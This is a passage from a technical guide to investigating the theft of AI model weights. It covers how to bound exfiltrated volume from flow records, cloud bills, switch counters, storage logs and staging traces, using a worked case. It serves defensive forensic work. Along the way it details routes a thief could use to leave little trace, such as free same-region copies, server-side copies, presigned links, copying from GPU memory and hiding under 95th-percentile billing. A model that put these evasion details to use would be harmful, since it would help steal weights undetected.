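The investigator first chooses a boundary, such as the links between a data center and the internet, and lists every point where traffic can cross it. Only records from those points count toward the total. Records from inside the boundary can still help identify which machine sent the data.

The next step is to merge the records that belong to one conversation. For NetFlow, this means adding up the byte counts of all records with the same addresses, ports and protocol. Azure's counts must also be added up, since each entry covers only the time since the previous one. A customer may also have two generations of Azure flow logs running at once, which can record the same traffic twice.

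Network address translation (NAT) gateways also cause double counting. A NAT gateway lets many machines share one public address by replacing the source address on each outgoing packet. If a machine sends 1.10 TB through the gateway, the logs may show 1.10 TB leaving the machine and another 1.10 TB leaving the gateway, as if from a different sender. AWS can record the original addresses in extra fields, but its default format leaves them out, and customers can't add fields to an existing flow log. Without those fields, investigators have to match the two sets of records by destination, time and size.

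A proxy is harder to deal with because it ends the incoming connection and opens a new one. The inner record therefore lists the proxy as the destination, and the byte counts of the two connections may differ slightly. The investigator should count the bytes on the outer connection and use the proxy's log to identify the machine that requested it.

Separating outbound from inbound data also takes care, because the side that opened a connection isn't always the side that sent the data. In Microsoft's example, an outside address connects to a machine in Azure, and the entries list 618,048 bytes as sent and 4,637,952 as received. "Sent" means sent by the side that opened the connection, so the larger number is the data that left Azure. An investigator who added up only the bytes sent would miss 88 percent of the traffic in this example, and nearly all of it in a theft where the intruder connected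 from outside and downloaded the files.

Downloads also produce outbound traffic, because the receiving machine keeps confirming what has arrived. If it sends one 52-byte confirmation for every two full packets, a 60 TB download of training data produces about 1 TB of outbound traffic. Dividing outbound bytes by outbound packets distinguishes this traffic from a bulk upload, because the average is near 52 bytes for confirmations and near 1,500 for a bulk upload.

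The investigator then subtracts the traffic that has a known explanation, such as answers to users, nightly backups and data sent to partners. For each explanation, the investigator should be able to point to a job that ran at the time and was supposed to send roughly that much data, not just to a familiar destination.

The upper bound is the remaining traffic plus the margin for sampling error and the most that could have passed during gaps in the records. It may include a lot of innocent traffic that nobody could identify. In the worked case, the 1.10 TB is the unexplained traffic to one address, and it doesn't count toward the lower bound until investigators tie that address to the intruder.

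### From bytes on the wire to bytes in a file

A flow record counts more than the contents of a file. The byte count in IPFIX includes each packet's headers as well as its contents, according to dotya.ml's copy of the official list of fields, and Azure's does too. In a typical file transfer, a 1,500-byte packet has 52 bytes of headers and 1,448 bytes of data, so the total on the wire is 3.6 percent larger than the data. Encryption usually adds a little over 0.1 percent for large files, which brings the overhead to about 3.7 percent:

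content = 1.10 TB ÷ 1.037 ≈ 1.06 TB

This is the figure to compare with the candidate table. Some versions of a model differ in size by less than the 0.04 TB between 1.10 and 1.06 TB, so an investigator who skipped this step could pick the wrong row.

The 3.7 percent holds only for full-size packets. Flow records also count packets, so the investigator can check the average size and subtract 52 bytes per packet instead of assuming a percentage. If the average were 700 bytes, the headers would add 8 percent. Flow records count resent packets twice, so a poor connection also makes the transfer look larger than the file. sFlow normally reports the size of the whole Ethernet frame, the outer wrapping used on a local network, which adds about another 1 percent.

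The 1.06 TB is the amount of data as the sender transmitted it. If someone compressed the files first, the originals were larger.

### Relays and private links

An upper bound from flow records can fail completely if the data left through a service the developer had approved. Suppose the developer sends 40 TB a month to a commercial storage provider, and the intruder copies a checkpoint to their own account with the same provider. Both accounts may use the same destination address, and encryption hides the account name from the network equipment. The flow records would then show more traffic to a familiar address, and the investigator may subtract all of it as legitimate.

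The relay can also be one of the developer's own machines, like the package server that OpenAI's agents used. Records at the network boundary then show the server as the sender, and only internal records can show which machine supplied the data.

The investigator therefore has to check each approved service separately, comparing its traffic volume with earlier weeks and with the jobs that should have produced it. If the provider can list which accounts received the data, that list resolves the question for that service. If nobody can account for 1 TB of the 40 TB, the investigator adds that 1 TB back to the upper bound.

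Traffic over private links may never cross the boundary the investigator chose. A developer may have a dedicated circuit to a partner's data center, or a direct connection between two cloud accounts, and routers on the internet links don't record traffic on either. AWS customers can't turn on flow logs for a connected network in someone else's account, so the developer may have to ask the partner for that network's logs.

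If neither side has logs, the investigator can use the link's capacity as an upper bound, but this rarely helps. In the 60-day window of the worked case, a 1 Gbit/s circuit can carry 648 TB, enough to transfer every copy in the candidate table more than thirty times.

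## Checking the total against cloud bills, interface counters and usage metrics

Flow records can have unnoticed gaps, so investigators should check their total against the traffic measurements that cloud providers keep for billing and network engineers keep for planning capacity. These records seldom identify a file or a recipient, but an intruder usually can't reach all of them.

After a ransomware gang attacked the British Library in October 2023, deleting logs and destroying servers, the library had to rely on traffic measurements from Jisc, its internet provider. Jisc measured 440 GB leaving the library's network at 1:30 a.m. on October 28, according to the British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024). The gang had copied about 600 GB of files in all. It may have compressed some of them before sending, or sent some at another time. Either way, an investigator with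 only Jisc's figure would have underestimated how much the gang took.

### What the records count

| Record | What it counts | Time resolution | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemized cloud usage report | Bytes and requests, by service and type of route | Hour, day or month | The provider; also anyone who can write to the customer's stored copy |
| Storage request metrics | Reads and bytes downloaded | 1 minute | The provider; the customer's administrators can turn them off |
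| Per-machine network metrics | All bytes a virtual machine sends, to any destination | 5 minutes or 1 minute | The provider |
| Switch and router counters | All bytes sent through a port | Often 5 minutes | Administrators of the device or of the server that stores the readings |
| Carrier's measurements | All bytes crossing the customer's connection | Often 5 minutes | The carrier |

AWS sends its most detailed usage report only to customers who have set it up. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* describes separate settings for breaking usage down by hour and by individual resource, such as one machine. The report goes to the customer's own storage, where an intruder with enough access could edit or delete it, so investigators should ask for a fresh copy and compare the two. If nobody set up the report, investigators can still download a simpler one for S3, Amazon's object store, which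 breaks usage down by operation, hour and bucket (a named container for stored objects).

S3's request metrics are more precise, but they are available only to customers who turned them on. AWS extended them to S3 Express One Zone, a high-performance type of storage, at the end of March 2026 (AWS, *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports request metrics in Amazon CloudWatch*, 2026).

AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* describes NetworkOut, the number of bytes a virtual machine sends through all its network interfaces. AWS's own systems report it, so an intruder who controls the machine can't easily falsify it. The metrics in AWS's *Collect network performance metrics* lack this protection because they come from a program running on the machine itself.

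### What a stolen checkpoint adds to the bill

AWS's *Amazon VPC* lists a price of $0.09 per GB for sending data from Ohio to the internet. At that price, the 1.10 TB in the worked case would cost $99. The charge would probably be nearer $92, because the price examples in AWS's *Amazon S3* count 1,024 GB to a terabyte, which suggests that AWS's gigabytes are gibibytes. If the traffic passed through a NAT gateway, AWS would add $0.045 per GB for processing, or about $46.

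Reading the files costs almost nothing. A program that read the 1.03 TB serving copy in 8 MB pieces would make about 129,000 requests. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists a price of $0.0004 per 1,000 reads from standard S3 storage in the eastern US, so the requests would cost about five cents.

These amounts are too small to notice in the total bill, since $92 is less than 0.0005 percent of a developer's $20 million monthly cloud bill. The hourly lines for the sending machine are much more useful. At about 5 GB an hour, the transfer would add about 43 cents to each line. If the machine normally sends only a few megabytes an hour to the internet, the increase is obvious to anyone who looks at those lines.

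Investigators should compare bytes rather than dollars, because large customers rarely pay list prices. Cloudflare's *What is AWS data transfer pricing?* lists a rate of $0.05 per GB for traffic above 150 TB a month. According to *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, AWS asks customers who send more than 500 TB a month to contact it about pricing, and offers free transfers to eligible customers who are moving all their data elsewhere. Many large customers also have contracts that give them a discount for committing to a minimum spend. If a developer hasn't yet reached its minimum, another $92 of usage may not change what it owes. The bytes should still appear in the detailed report, which lists usage, rates and costs separately, according to AWS's *COST03-BP01 Configure detailed information sources*.

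### Reconciling the records

An investigator comparing two records has to total the traffic crossing the same boundary during the same hours in each. AWS's S3 usage report gives times in UTC, so the investigator should convert the other records to UTC and start and end them on the hour. If a transfer starts at 10:40, its first hourly line also includes traffic from the previous 40 minutes.

The next step is to convert the units. In the worked case, the bill for the sending machine should show about 1,024 GB over the 9 days, which is 1.10 TB in decimal units. An investigator who reads the bill as 1.02 TB might match it to one of the 1.03 TB checkpoints too soon. Like a total from flow records, the billed figure probably includes packet headers.

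Some differences between the records are normal:

- NetworkOut is usually higher than the internet line on the bill because, as AWS explains, it counts outbound traffic wherever it went. A machine that reads 1.03 TB from the object store sends back about 0.02 TB of confirmations, and these count too.
- The bill can exceed what the recipient got. In AWS's example, a customer stops a 10 GB download after 2 GB, but AWS has already sent 3 GB and charges for all of it.
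- Request metrics can be higher or lower than the bill. AWS's *Metrics and dimensions* warns that some data points may never arrive, but the metrics also include some reads that AWS doesn't charge for.
- Storage access logs can be incomplete. AWS delivers them on a "best-effort basis", and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that usage reports might include requests missing from the delivered logs. Duplicate log records are also possible, and these make the log total too high.

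If the bill is still higher after these corrections, the surplus is evidence of an unlogged transfer. Suppose the bill shows that one bucket sent 600 binary gigabytes (644 GB) to the internet in a day, but the access logs account for only 400 GB. Interrupted downloads could explain up to 4 GB of the difference, and in earlier weeks the logs typically fell short by 1 percent, or about 6 GB here. The remaining 234 GB is unexplained.

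AWS says log records are rarely lost, so a shortfall of more than a third needs another explanation. The investigator should check whether someone changed the bucket's logging settings that day. AWS warns that such changes take time to work, and that some requests may go unlogged in the hour after someone turns logging on. Until the investigator finds an innocent explanation, the 234 GB belongs in the upper bound.

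The investigator should run the same comparison on several weeks before the breach window to learn how closely the records normally agree. If they usually differ by 1 percent for a bucket that sends 500 TB a month, that 5 TB difference could hide nearly five of the 8-bit copies. For a machine that sends 2 TB a month, 1 percent is only 20 GB, so it's better to reconcile each machine and bucket separately than to compare totals for the whole company.

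### Transfers with little or no egress charge

A developer can lose a checkpoint without paying any egress charge. AWS doesn't charge for data that S3 sends to machines in the same region, even if they belong to another customer's account. Data can also move over private connections at reduced rates. The table gives approximate AWS charges for moving the 1.03 TB copy and the billing lines that investigators should check.

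| Route | Transfer charge | Lines to check |
|---|---|---|
| S3 to a machine or another account in the same region | None | Bytes on a zero-cost line; read requests |
| S3 to CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network | None for this step | Bytes on a zero-cost line; CloudFront's charge for sending the data on |
| One private network to another in the same region, by direct peering | None within one zone (a group of data centers); $10 on each side between zones | Regional transfer lines |
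| S3 to another region | $19 from Oregon to Virginia | Transfer lines for both regions |
| AWS to a data center, by private circuit | $19 from Ohio to Montreal | Hourly port charge; the circuit's transfer lines |

The last price comes from the storage company NetApp. The usage types in AWS's *Understanding data transfer charges* can help an investigator tell the routes apart, but CloudFront's billing lines look so similar to those for ordinary internet traffic that the investigator also has to check the product code.

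The AWS usage report still includes free transfers, summarized by bucket and hour, so an investigator who filters out lines with no cost would remove the evidence. These lines can be hard to interpret because they don't identify the recipient, and ordinary training and inference jobs produce similar ones. The investigator therefore has to match the bytes to known jobs, as with flow records.

Copying directly from one bucket to another can leave even less evidence. If someone has AWS copy an object into a different account in the same region, S3's request metrics count one read of the source object, but AWS doesn't bill for it. Copying all 206 shards with one request each would add 206 reads, compared with about 129,000 for a download in 8 MB pieces. AWS charges the receiving account for storing the new copy, so if the intruder controls that account, AWS can see the charge but the developer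 can't.

Other charges may reveal a transfer that was itself free. AWS charges for each gigabyte read from its cheaper storage for rarely used data, wherever the data goes. A developer may keep old checkpoints there, and a retrieval charge for a checkpoint that nobody had a reason to open is a strong lead. Traffic between a machine and S3 also incurs the NAT processing charge if it passes through a NAT gateway. For the 1.03 TB copy, this would be about $43. The charge doesn't apply if the private network has a gateway endpoint, a free direct route to S3.

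Private connections can add their own charges to a cloud bill. AWS's *Overview of Data Transfer Costs for Common Architectures* lists hourly fees for private circuits, virtual private networks and Transit Gateway, a service that joins many private networks. If one of these fees first appears during the breach window and nobody at the company ordered the connection, the intruder may have created it. A connection the company already had would cost the same per hour as before, so only its data transfer charges could change. AWS cautions that its storage dashboard, Storage Lens, doesn't classify requests made through PrivateLink, one of its private connection services, so a low figure there doesn't prove that little data left.

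Some providers don't charge for egress. Cloudflare advertises this for its object store, R2. A developer that keeps checkpoints in such a service may have no transfer charge to examine and would have to rely on request counts and access logs.

### Billing delay

Request metrics and NetworkOut are better than a bill for catching a transfer in progress. AWS updates its detailed report of charges at least once a day until it finalizes them, and a new report can take up to 24 hours to arrive. By then, a thief with a fast connection could have finished copying the weights.

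The delay can also make early totals too low. In the worked case, the window closed on October 30, before the month's charges were final. Investigators should save the report each time they use it and repeat the reconciliation when the final version arrives. Otherwise they could mistake late billing lines for missing traffic.

### Data centers with no usage bill

A developer that owns its data centers has no cloud bill for the traffic leaving them, but its switches and routers count the bytes each port has sent since the device last restarted. Monitoring software reads these counts every few minutes, and the difference between two readings is the number of bytes sent in that interval.

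Older 32-bit counters restart from zero after 4.29 GB. A port sending at 10 Gbit/s reaches that point every 3.4 seconds, so five-minute readings are useless at that speed. A 64-bit counter would take about 47 years to restart even at 100 Gbit/s, so a sudden drop in one usually means that the device restarted or that someone cleared the count. The investigator should find out which, because the traffic between the previous reading and the reset is missing.

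Interface counters cover every packet but don't record addresses, so they can show whether the flow records are complete but not where the data went. Suppose the counters on the internet links show 400 TB leaving over 9 days, while the flow records add up to 398.5 TB. The counters normally include 18 bytes of Ethernet framing per packet, which flow records usually leave out. For full-size packets, the framing alone would make the counters about 1.2 percent, or 4.8 TB, higher. Switches count packets as well as bytes, so the investigator can subtract the framing exactly.

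If the 400 TB is the figure after that correction, 1.5 TB is missing from the flow records. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, because with 1-in-4,096 sampling and mostly full-size packets, the margin on 400 TB is about 0.1 TB. The missing traffic could have an innocent cause, but it is more than enough for an 8-bit copy of the model. The investigator can compare the totals hour by hour and port by port to find where the flow records are incomplete.

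An investigator can check the developer's counters against the carrier's measurements, but the carrier's invoice may not reveal a theft. Carriers often charge by the 95th percentile: they measure the average rate every five minutes, discard the highest 5 percent of the month's readings and charge for the highest one left. In a 30-day month, this discards the busiest 36 hours. A thief could send 1 TB in 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s without changing the invoice. The investigator should ask the carrier for the five-minute readings, which would show the spike.

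## Reconstructing which checkpoint files were read from storage logs

Network and billing records can show that about a terabyte left, but they rarely identify the files. Storage logs can identify them, because a program must request each shard from an object store by name. In the worked case, one service role (an identity for programs rather than people) read 198 of the 206 shards of the current 8-bit copy in full, or 990 of 1,030 GB (96 percent). Investigators still have to account for the other eight shards and find out who was using the role.

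A program can request a whole object or only a range of its bytes. A 5 GB shard produces one log entry if the program fetches it in a single request, and 625 entries if it fetches 8 MB at a time.

### The two AWS logs

AWS has two logs of object reads, both off by default. CloudTrail, the general audit log, can record each read as a "data event". AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* explains that an event identifies the user or role, the login session, the source address and the object. For some operations, including ordinary reads, it may also give the number of bytes transferred. Events usually arrive within five minutes.

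CloudTrail's Event history page never includes data events, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, so an investigator who looks only there will find no object reads, even if some occurred. Cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail* describes a case in which credentials had leaked and data event logging was off. The logs showed that nobody had used the credentials to change the company's infrastructure, but not whether anyone had used them to download data.

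AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events. If a thousand inference servers each loaded the 8-bit copy once a day in 8 MB pieces, logging the reads would cost about $129 a day. A large developer can afford that, so price is a poor reason to leave checkpoint buckets unlogged. The cost matters more to a company that wants to log everything it stores. The review site Yelp uses server access logs, which are cheaper, and describes its approach in an engineering post (Yelp, 2025).

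Server access logs are better than CloudTrail for measuring how much of a file someone read. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* lists fields for the bytes sent, the object's full size, the status code and a request ID. The byte count leaves out protocol overhead, so an investigator can compare it directly with file sizes. If both logs were on, the investigator can match entries by request ID, taking the session details from CloudTrail and the bytes from the access log.

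Most access log records arrive within a few hours. Yelp found that less than 0.001 percent arrived more than a couple of days late, though some took nine days. If the role in the worked case read its 198 shards in 8 MB pieces, it made about 124,000 requests, so perhaps one record would be more than a couple of days late. Yelp's figure does not include records that never arrived.

According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, CloudTrail omits requests with invalid credentials, while server access logs include them. Both include requests denied because a valid account lacked permission. Customers can use a digital signature to check CloudTrail files for tampering, but access logs have no such check.

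### Changes to AWS logging in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, AWS introduced event aggregation for CloudTrail, which condenses data events into five-minute summaries (AWS, 2025). AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for aggregated events* shows that these summaries include the number of events but not the bytes transferred. In its example, one resource received 20 of 30 calls, and one caller made 20 of them. The summary doesn't pair callers with resources, so that caller could have made anywhere from 10 to 20 calls to that resource. Another template groups the counts by resource and lists who used each one, which is more useful for tracing a theft.

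AWS shows customers how to save money by sending only summaries of events to their analysis systems. If a developer has done this, investigators need to get the full events from the bucket where CloudTrail stores them. AWS also extended its alerts for unusual activity to data events, but the alerts for unusual call rates count only writes, so a mass download wouldn't trigger one.

Since June 2026, AWS has also been able to send server access logs to its monitoring service, according to its *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (2026). The older method requires a destination bucket in the same account, where an intruder with enough access could delete the logs, but the newer one can deliver them to a different account. Delivery is no faster, and the fields listed in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* still don't include which bytes of an object someone requested.

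### Google Cloud, Azure and GPU clouds

The other large providers record similar information, and their read logs are also off by default.

| Log | Identifies the account | Gives bytes sent |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail data events | Yes | For some operations |
| AWS server access logs | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud Data Access audit logs | Usually | No |
| Google Cloud usage logs | No, only the network address | Yes |
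| Azure storage resource logs | Depends on how the requester logged in | Yes |

On Google Cloud, an investigator may need both logs and has to match them by object, address and time. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, the audit logs don't track access to public objects, and they omit the account and address for some downloads through a logged-in browser. They also put reads, metadata requests and listings in one category, DATA_READ, so a count of those entries overstates the number of reads.

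An investigator with only Google's basic Logs Viewer role can't see Data Access logs in their default location, and could wrongly conclude that the logs don't exist. Google also creates simpler files, called usage logs, every hour for each bucket where a customer has set them up, according to Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs*.

Azure collects storage logs only after a customer creates a diagnostic setting for each resource, as Google Cloud's *Collect Microsoft Azure Resource logs* explains. To capture reads, the setting has to include the StorageRead category, which Microsoft lists separately from writes and deletions. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* gives a query that adds up the bytes read from each container, Azure's equivalent of a bucket.

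Azure also has a version of the log with added labels for sensitive data. Microsoft notes that one entry in it can stand for several events, so investigators should use the count in each entry instead of counting rows. Entries also include a hash of the authentication token, so an investigator can group reads with the same hash, which presumably used the same token, even if the log doesn't name a person.

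GPU clouds, which rent out processors for AI work, often have object stores that accept the same commands as S3 but may not keep the same logs. One such provider, CoreWeave, also runs a cache called LOTA that keeps recently used objects on the local disks of its GPU machines. A developer that stores checkpoints with a GPU cloud should ask whether it logs reads by default, and whether the log includes reads served from a cache.

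### Selecting the right entries

The investigator starts with every log entry in the time window that names an object in the candidate table, including entries for older versions, which may remain readable after someone overwrites or deletes the object. CloudTrail files events by delivery time, so an event from just before midnight UTC may be in the next day's folder. AWS advises searching both days' folders.

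AWS's sample queries for investigating a user select only GetObject, PutObject and DeleteObject operations. An investigator who runs them unchanged will miss CopyObject, which duplicates an object inside the cloud.

Access logs can also contain lines that a search program can't interpret. Some fields hold text that the requester supplied, and Yelp found that stray quotation marks in that text caused its parser to produce empty rows. The investigator should find the original line behind each empty row. Yelp also converts each day's logs into a searchable table, which may leave out entries that arrive late, so anyone using such a table should search the raw logs as well.

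The next step is to separate actual reads from other requests:

| Event | Entry in an AWS server access log | What the requester received |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | REST.GET.BUCKET | Names and sizes of objects |
| Metadata request | REST.HEAD.OBJECT | Details of one object, such as its size |
| Failed read | REST.GET.OBJECT with an error status, such as 403 | An error message |
| Partial read | REST.GET.OBJECT with status 206, or fewer bytes sent than the object's size | Part of the object |
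| Full read | REST.GET.OBJECT with status 200 and bytes sent equal to the object's size | The whole object |

The requester receives weights only from a partial or full read. A failed read can still have a byte count, which is the size of the error message (243 bytes in one of Yelp's examples).

### Tracing a role to a person or machine

Many programs and people may use the same role, each with temporary credentials, but the log entry usually includes a session name after the role's name. In an example from AWS, the requester field ends in "ADFS-Dev/bob@example.com", where ADFS-Dev is the role and bob@example.com identifies the person. For a role attached to a virtual machine, the session name is normally the machine's ID.

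CloudTrail records each request for temporary credentials, including who made it, from what address, and the ID of the key they received. The same key ID appears in the data events for reads, so the investigator can match each read to a request. This is better evidence of identity than the session name, which the requester can often choose. If the requester was using another role, the investigator traces that role in the same way until the trail reaches a person or a machine. If it ends at a machine, login records may show who was controlling it.

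The investigator should count shards separately for each machine, not for the role as a whole. If the inference servers in the worked case used the same role as the intruder, any server that loaded the model during the window would have read all 206 shards. Adding its reads to the intruder's would hide the eight shards missing from the intruder's reads. Counting by session can make a complete download look partial, because temporary credentials usually expire within hours and a long download may span many sessions, none of which covers the whole checkpoint.

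### Calculating how much of each shard was read

The investigator first removes duplicate log records, which have the same request ID. According to AWS, CloudTrail gives each event its own ID so that duplicates can be identified. Two requests for the same shard have different IDs, so both stay in the data, but any overlapping bytes count only once toward the fraction read.

If the investigator knows which bytes each request covered, they can calculate the fraction of a shard that was read by sorting the ranges by starting point, merging any that overlap, adding up the merged lengths and dividing by the shard's size. Suppose a program requested the first 3 GB of a 5 GB shard, and then the part from 2 GB to 4 GB. The store sent 5 GB in total, but the merged range is 4 GB long, so the program read 80 percent of the shard.

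AWS's logs normally don't include the byte range requested. In *How can I log byte-range information of Byte-Range fetches*, a user tested both logs with partial reads and found the range in neither. Apache Hadoop's *s3a audit logs to publish range start/end of GET requests* describes the same problem in server access logs. It also says the length of the data is lost, but the bytes-sent field gives the length of each response.

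Without the ranges, the investigator can only calculate limits:

largest single read ≤ distinct bytes read ≤ the smaller of (total bytes sent, shard size)

The 3 GB and 2 GB requests together read between 3 GB and 5 GB of distinct data, or 60 to 100 percent of the shard. For 625 requests of 8 MB each, the range is 8 MB to 5 GB, which is almost useless, because the program could in principle have fetched the same 8 MB every time.

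The pattern of requests usually indicates whether a whole shard was read. Ordinary download programs divide a file into equal pieces and fetch each piece once, apart from retries. If the number of requests for a shard matches its number of pieces, and the requests are close together in time, the program very probably read the whole shard. Most shards aren't an exact multiple of the piece size, so one request should be shorter and match the length of the remainder.

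Hadoop, a widely used set of data-processing programs, can write the byte range of each request into the Referer header, a text field that S3's access logs keep. Apache Hadoop's *Object Store Auditing* warns that code using the same credentials can bypass this feature, so a file may have been read even if the logs show no range for it.

### The eight missing shards

The role in the worked case may not have read the other eight shards. Alternatively, it may have read them from a cache, or read them normally while AWS lost the log records.

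If the role never read the missing shards, the order of its other reads may show why. Download programs often fetch files in name order. If the missing shards are the last ones, numbers 199 to 206, the download probably stopped early, and the investigator should look for an expired credential or a lost connection at that time. If they are scattered through the checkpoint, the reads of those shards more likely failed, and the failed attempts should appear in the log with error codes.

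A cache can hold a shard only if a program fetched it earlier. The current copy dates from October 2, so the investigator can search the logs from that date for an earlier read of the eight shards by the same machine or by the cache that serves it. The files may also still be on the machine's disk. If there was no earlier read and the logs are otherwise complete, a cache is unlikely to have supplied the shards.

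Random loss of log records is also an unlikely explanation for the missing shards. If the program read each shard in one request and 1 percent of records were lost, about two of the 206 shards would be expected to be missing from the log, and the chance of eight or more missing would be about 1 in 1,000. If the program read in 8 MB pieces, a shard would be missing only if all 625 of its records were lost, which random loss can't explain.

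AWS could still have lost every access log record for a period. If so, the missing shards should be consecutive in the order of reads, and other users' requests to the bucket should also be missing from the log for that period. If other users' requests still appear, the log was probably working. CloudTrail provides a separate check if data events were on. If the records were lost, the usage report should also show 40 GB more than the access log accounts for. Records can arrive late, so the investigator should repeat the search at least nine days after the window closes.

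Until one of these tests settles the matter, investigators can say only that the role read between 990 GB and 1,030 GB from this copy.

### Telling theft from routine work

Inference servers, evaluation jobs and restores after a crash all read every shard, as a thief would, so the investigator has to look at what happened before and after the read.

A routine read should match a job in the developer's scheduling system that started shortly before the read, on the same machine, and used that machine's processors afterwards. An evaluation job should also have produced results. If a machine without enough memory to run the model read a terabyte of weights, it probably wasn't loading the model to use it, although it could have been making a backup.

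The speed of a read also helps distinguish theft from routine use. Idle processors are expensive, so developers try to load weights in minutes. At 11 Mbit/s, the average rate of the outbound transfer in the worked case, loading the 8-bit copy would take almost nine days. No routine job would load a model that slowly. But a fast read doesn't rule out theft, because an intruder may copy the files to a disk first and send them later.

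Charts make unusual reads easier to find. In a 2026 post, Yelp describes plotting the part of a table that each request read against the time of the request. One-off queries, daily jobs and repeat processing of old data each formed a distinct pattern. An investigator could plot checkpoint shard numbers the same way and compare the suspicious read with a few months of normal ones.

Developers can also label their own requests. Google Cloud lets a program attach up to four labels, such as a job name, and keeps them in the audit log. If every routine job does this, reads without a label stand out. The requester writes the label, so the investigator still has to check that the job existed.

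### Server-side copies, replication and snapshots

When someone copies an object directly from one bucket to another, AWS creates two log records, one for the read and one for the write. If the destination belongs to the intruder, the developer's access log has only the read record, which is logged as REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET, so a search for REST.GET.OBJECT won't find it. Google Cloud also creates two entries, and its read entry includes the destination bucket's name.

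AWS logs changes to automatic replication rules by default and keeps the entries for 90 days, so an investigator can list every rule that someone added or changed in the window. A new rule normally applies only to objects saved after the rule was created. In the worked case, a rule created in mid-September would have copied the October 2 checkpoint but not the September 3 one.

A snapshot is a copy of a whole disk at one moment. If someone shares a snapshot of a disk that held weights, another account can read the weights without accessing the object store. CloudTrail logs the change in sharing by default. Programs can also read a snapshot block by block, and AWS's *Logging data events* lists those reads as a separate event type that customers have to turn on. The log entries identify disk blocks, not files, so the investigator needs the disk's file layout to work out which shards the blocks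 belong to.

### Pre-signed links

A pre-signed link is a web address that lets anyone who has it download an object for a limited time. The link is signed with an account's credentials, so the log lists that account as the requester no matter who used the link. The network address in the log entry belongs to the downloader or to a proxy.

S3's access logs mark requests made through presigned links as "QueryString" in the authentication type field. Creating a link leaves no entry in the storage log because a program can compute the signature locally. But the logged web address normally includes the time of signing, so the investigator can check who was using the account at that moment. Each link covers one object, so a thief would need 206 links to download the whole 8-bit copy this way.

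### Decryption-key logs

Logs of encryption key use can reveal reads even when storage logging was off. If a developer encrypts its S3 objects with a key in AWS's key management service, S3 has to send that service a decryption request before it can return an object. CloudTrail logs these requests by default as management events, usually with the object's name. In the worked case, entries for the eight missing shards would be good evidence that the role read them.

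Many developers won't have key logs that show which files were read. S3's default encryption uses keys that Amazon manages and produces no entries in the customer's key log. S3 Bucket Keys, a cost-saving option, reduces requests to the key service, and the remaining log entries contain only the bucket's name. Google Cloud and Azure have key-use logs too, but customers have to turn them on.

A log of object keys doesn't show how much of each object S3 sent. An entry for a shard could come from a full read, a read of a few bytes, or a download that failed halfway.

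### Reads outside the object store

Checkpoints on a cluster file system need different records. AWS's data events for its FSx file storage cover requests made through its programming interface, so they can miss reads by a machine connected to the file system. Lustre, a file system common in training clusters, can count the bytes that each computing job reads. If the developer's monitoring software saved those counts, an investigator can look for a job that read far more than its purpose required. The counts don't show which files were read, but in the worked case, a job that read 14 TB could have read the full training state.

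Reads of checkpoint copies on the local disks of inference servers are harder to track. The object store logs the server's original download, which is legitimate, but has no record of later reads from the disk. The server's operating system can log each time a program opens a file, but usually only if an administrator has set this up. File access times are less reliable, because many systems update them rarely or not at all, and a later routine read may replace the time of the suspicious one.

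An intruder with full control of a server running the model might copy the weights from GPU memory without opening a checkpoint file, so neither the storage logs nor the file records would show a read. The investigator would have to rely on records of the programs that ran on the server and the data it sent. The copied data could also differ in size from every checkpoint in the candidate table, because inference software may rearrange the weights or change their precision when it loads them.

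## Traces left when files are gathered and prepared for transfer

In the worked case, storage logs show one role reading 990 GB of shards, and flow records show 1.10 TB going to an unfamiliar address. Neither record shows what happened to the files in between. If the intruder staged the files, collecting them somewhere before sending them, traces of that staging can connect the reads to the transfer.

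Staging is more likely with a checkpoint than with a few documents. The machines that can read weights often have no direct route to the internet, so the intruder has to move the files to one that does. Reading and sending may also run at very different speeds, and the data has to sit somewhere while it waits. Investigators can calculate how much:

minimum staged data = largest value of (bytes read so far − bytes sent so far)

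Suppose the role in the worked case read its 990 GB in three hours. The transfer averaged about 5 GB an hour, so only 15 GB would have left by then. If the transfer carried those files, some disk or bucket must have held at least 975 GB, and investigators should look for it. If the role read the files as slowly as the transfer sent them, the amount read but not yet sent would stay near zero, and there may never have been a staged copy.

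### What each trace can show

| Trace | What it can establish | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden growth in disk use | Volume, and when the data arrived | A training job saves a checkpoint; a server caches weights |
| Archives and numbered parts | Content, if readable; the volume prepared | Backups; files packed for a partner |
| New or temporary bucket | Volume; intent, if the intruder's account created it | Migrations and short tests |
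| Unfinished multipart upload | The least that arrived; the destination | A backup or upload job crashes |
| Process and command records | Intent; often the file names and destination | Engineers and scheduled jobs run the same tools |
| File-system metadata | Names, sizes and times, sometimes after deletion | Clean-up scripts delete temporary files |
| Transfer-tool logs | Completion, file by file | Routine synchronization between sites |
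| Account on an outside service | That data left, and often its content | Staff share files through personal accounts |

Of these traces, only unfinished uploads, transfer-tool logs and accounts on outside services can show that data left the network. A complete archive on an internal disk, with no matching outbound traffic, is evidence that someone prepared a theft but not that they carried it out.

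Monitoring software usually records free disk space every few minutes. Copying the 8-bit serving checkpoint to a disk would use 1.03 TB, and packing it into an archive before deleting the loose files would briefly use about twice that. The change would be obvious on an office server but would go unnoticed on a training machine that saves many terabytes a day. These records can also rule machines out, because a disk that never had more than 800 GB free during the window can't have held a newly staged copy of the whole checkpoint.

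Programs that split an archive normally number the parts, so even a few leftovers show roughly how many there were. If k parts survive at random and the highest number among them is m, the usual estimate of the total is:

estimated parts = m + m/k − 1

Suppose investigators find five leftover parts of 5 GB each, and the highest is number 172. The intruder prepared at least 172 parts, or 860 GB, and the estimated total is about 205 parts, or 1.03 TB. With five parts the estimate is rough, and the true number could be as high as about 310 at 95 percent confidence. The leftover parts may also not be a random sample. If a program deleted each part after sending it, only the last ones would remain, and the highest number would be close to the total.

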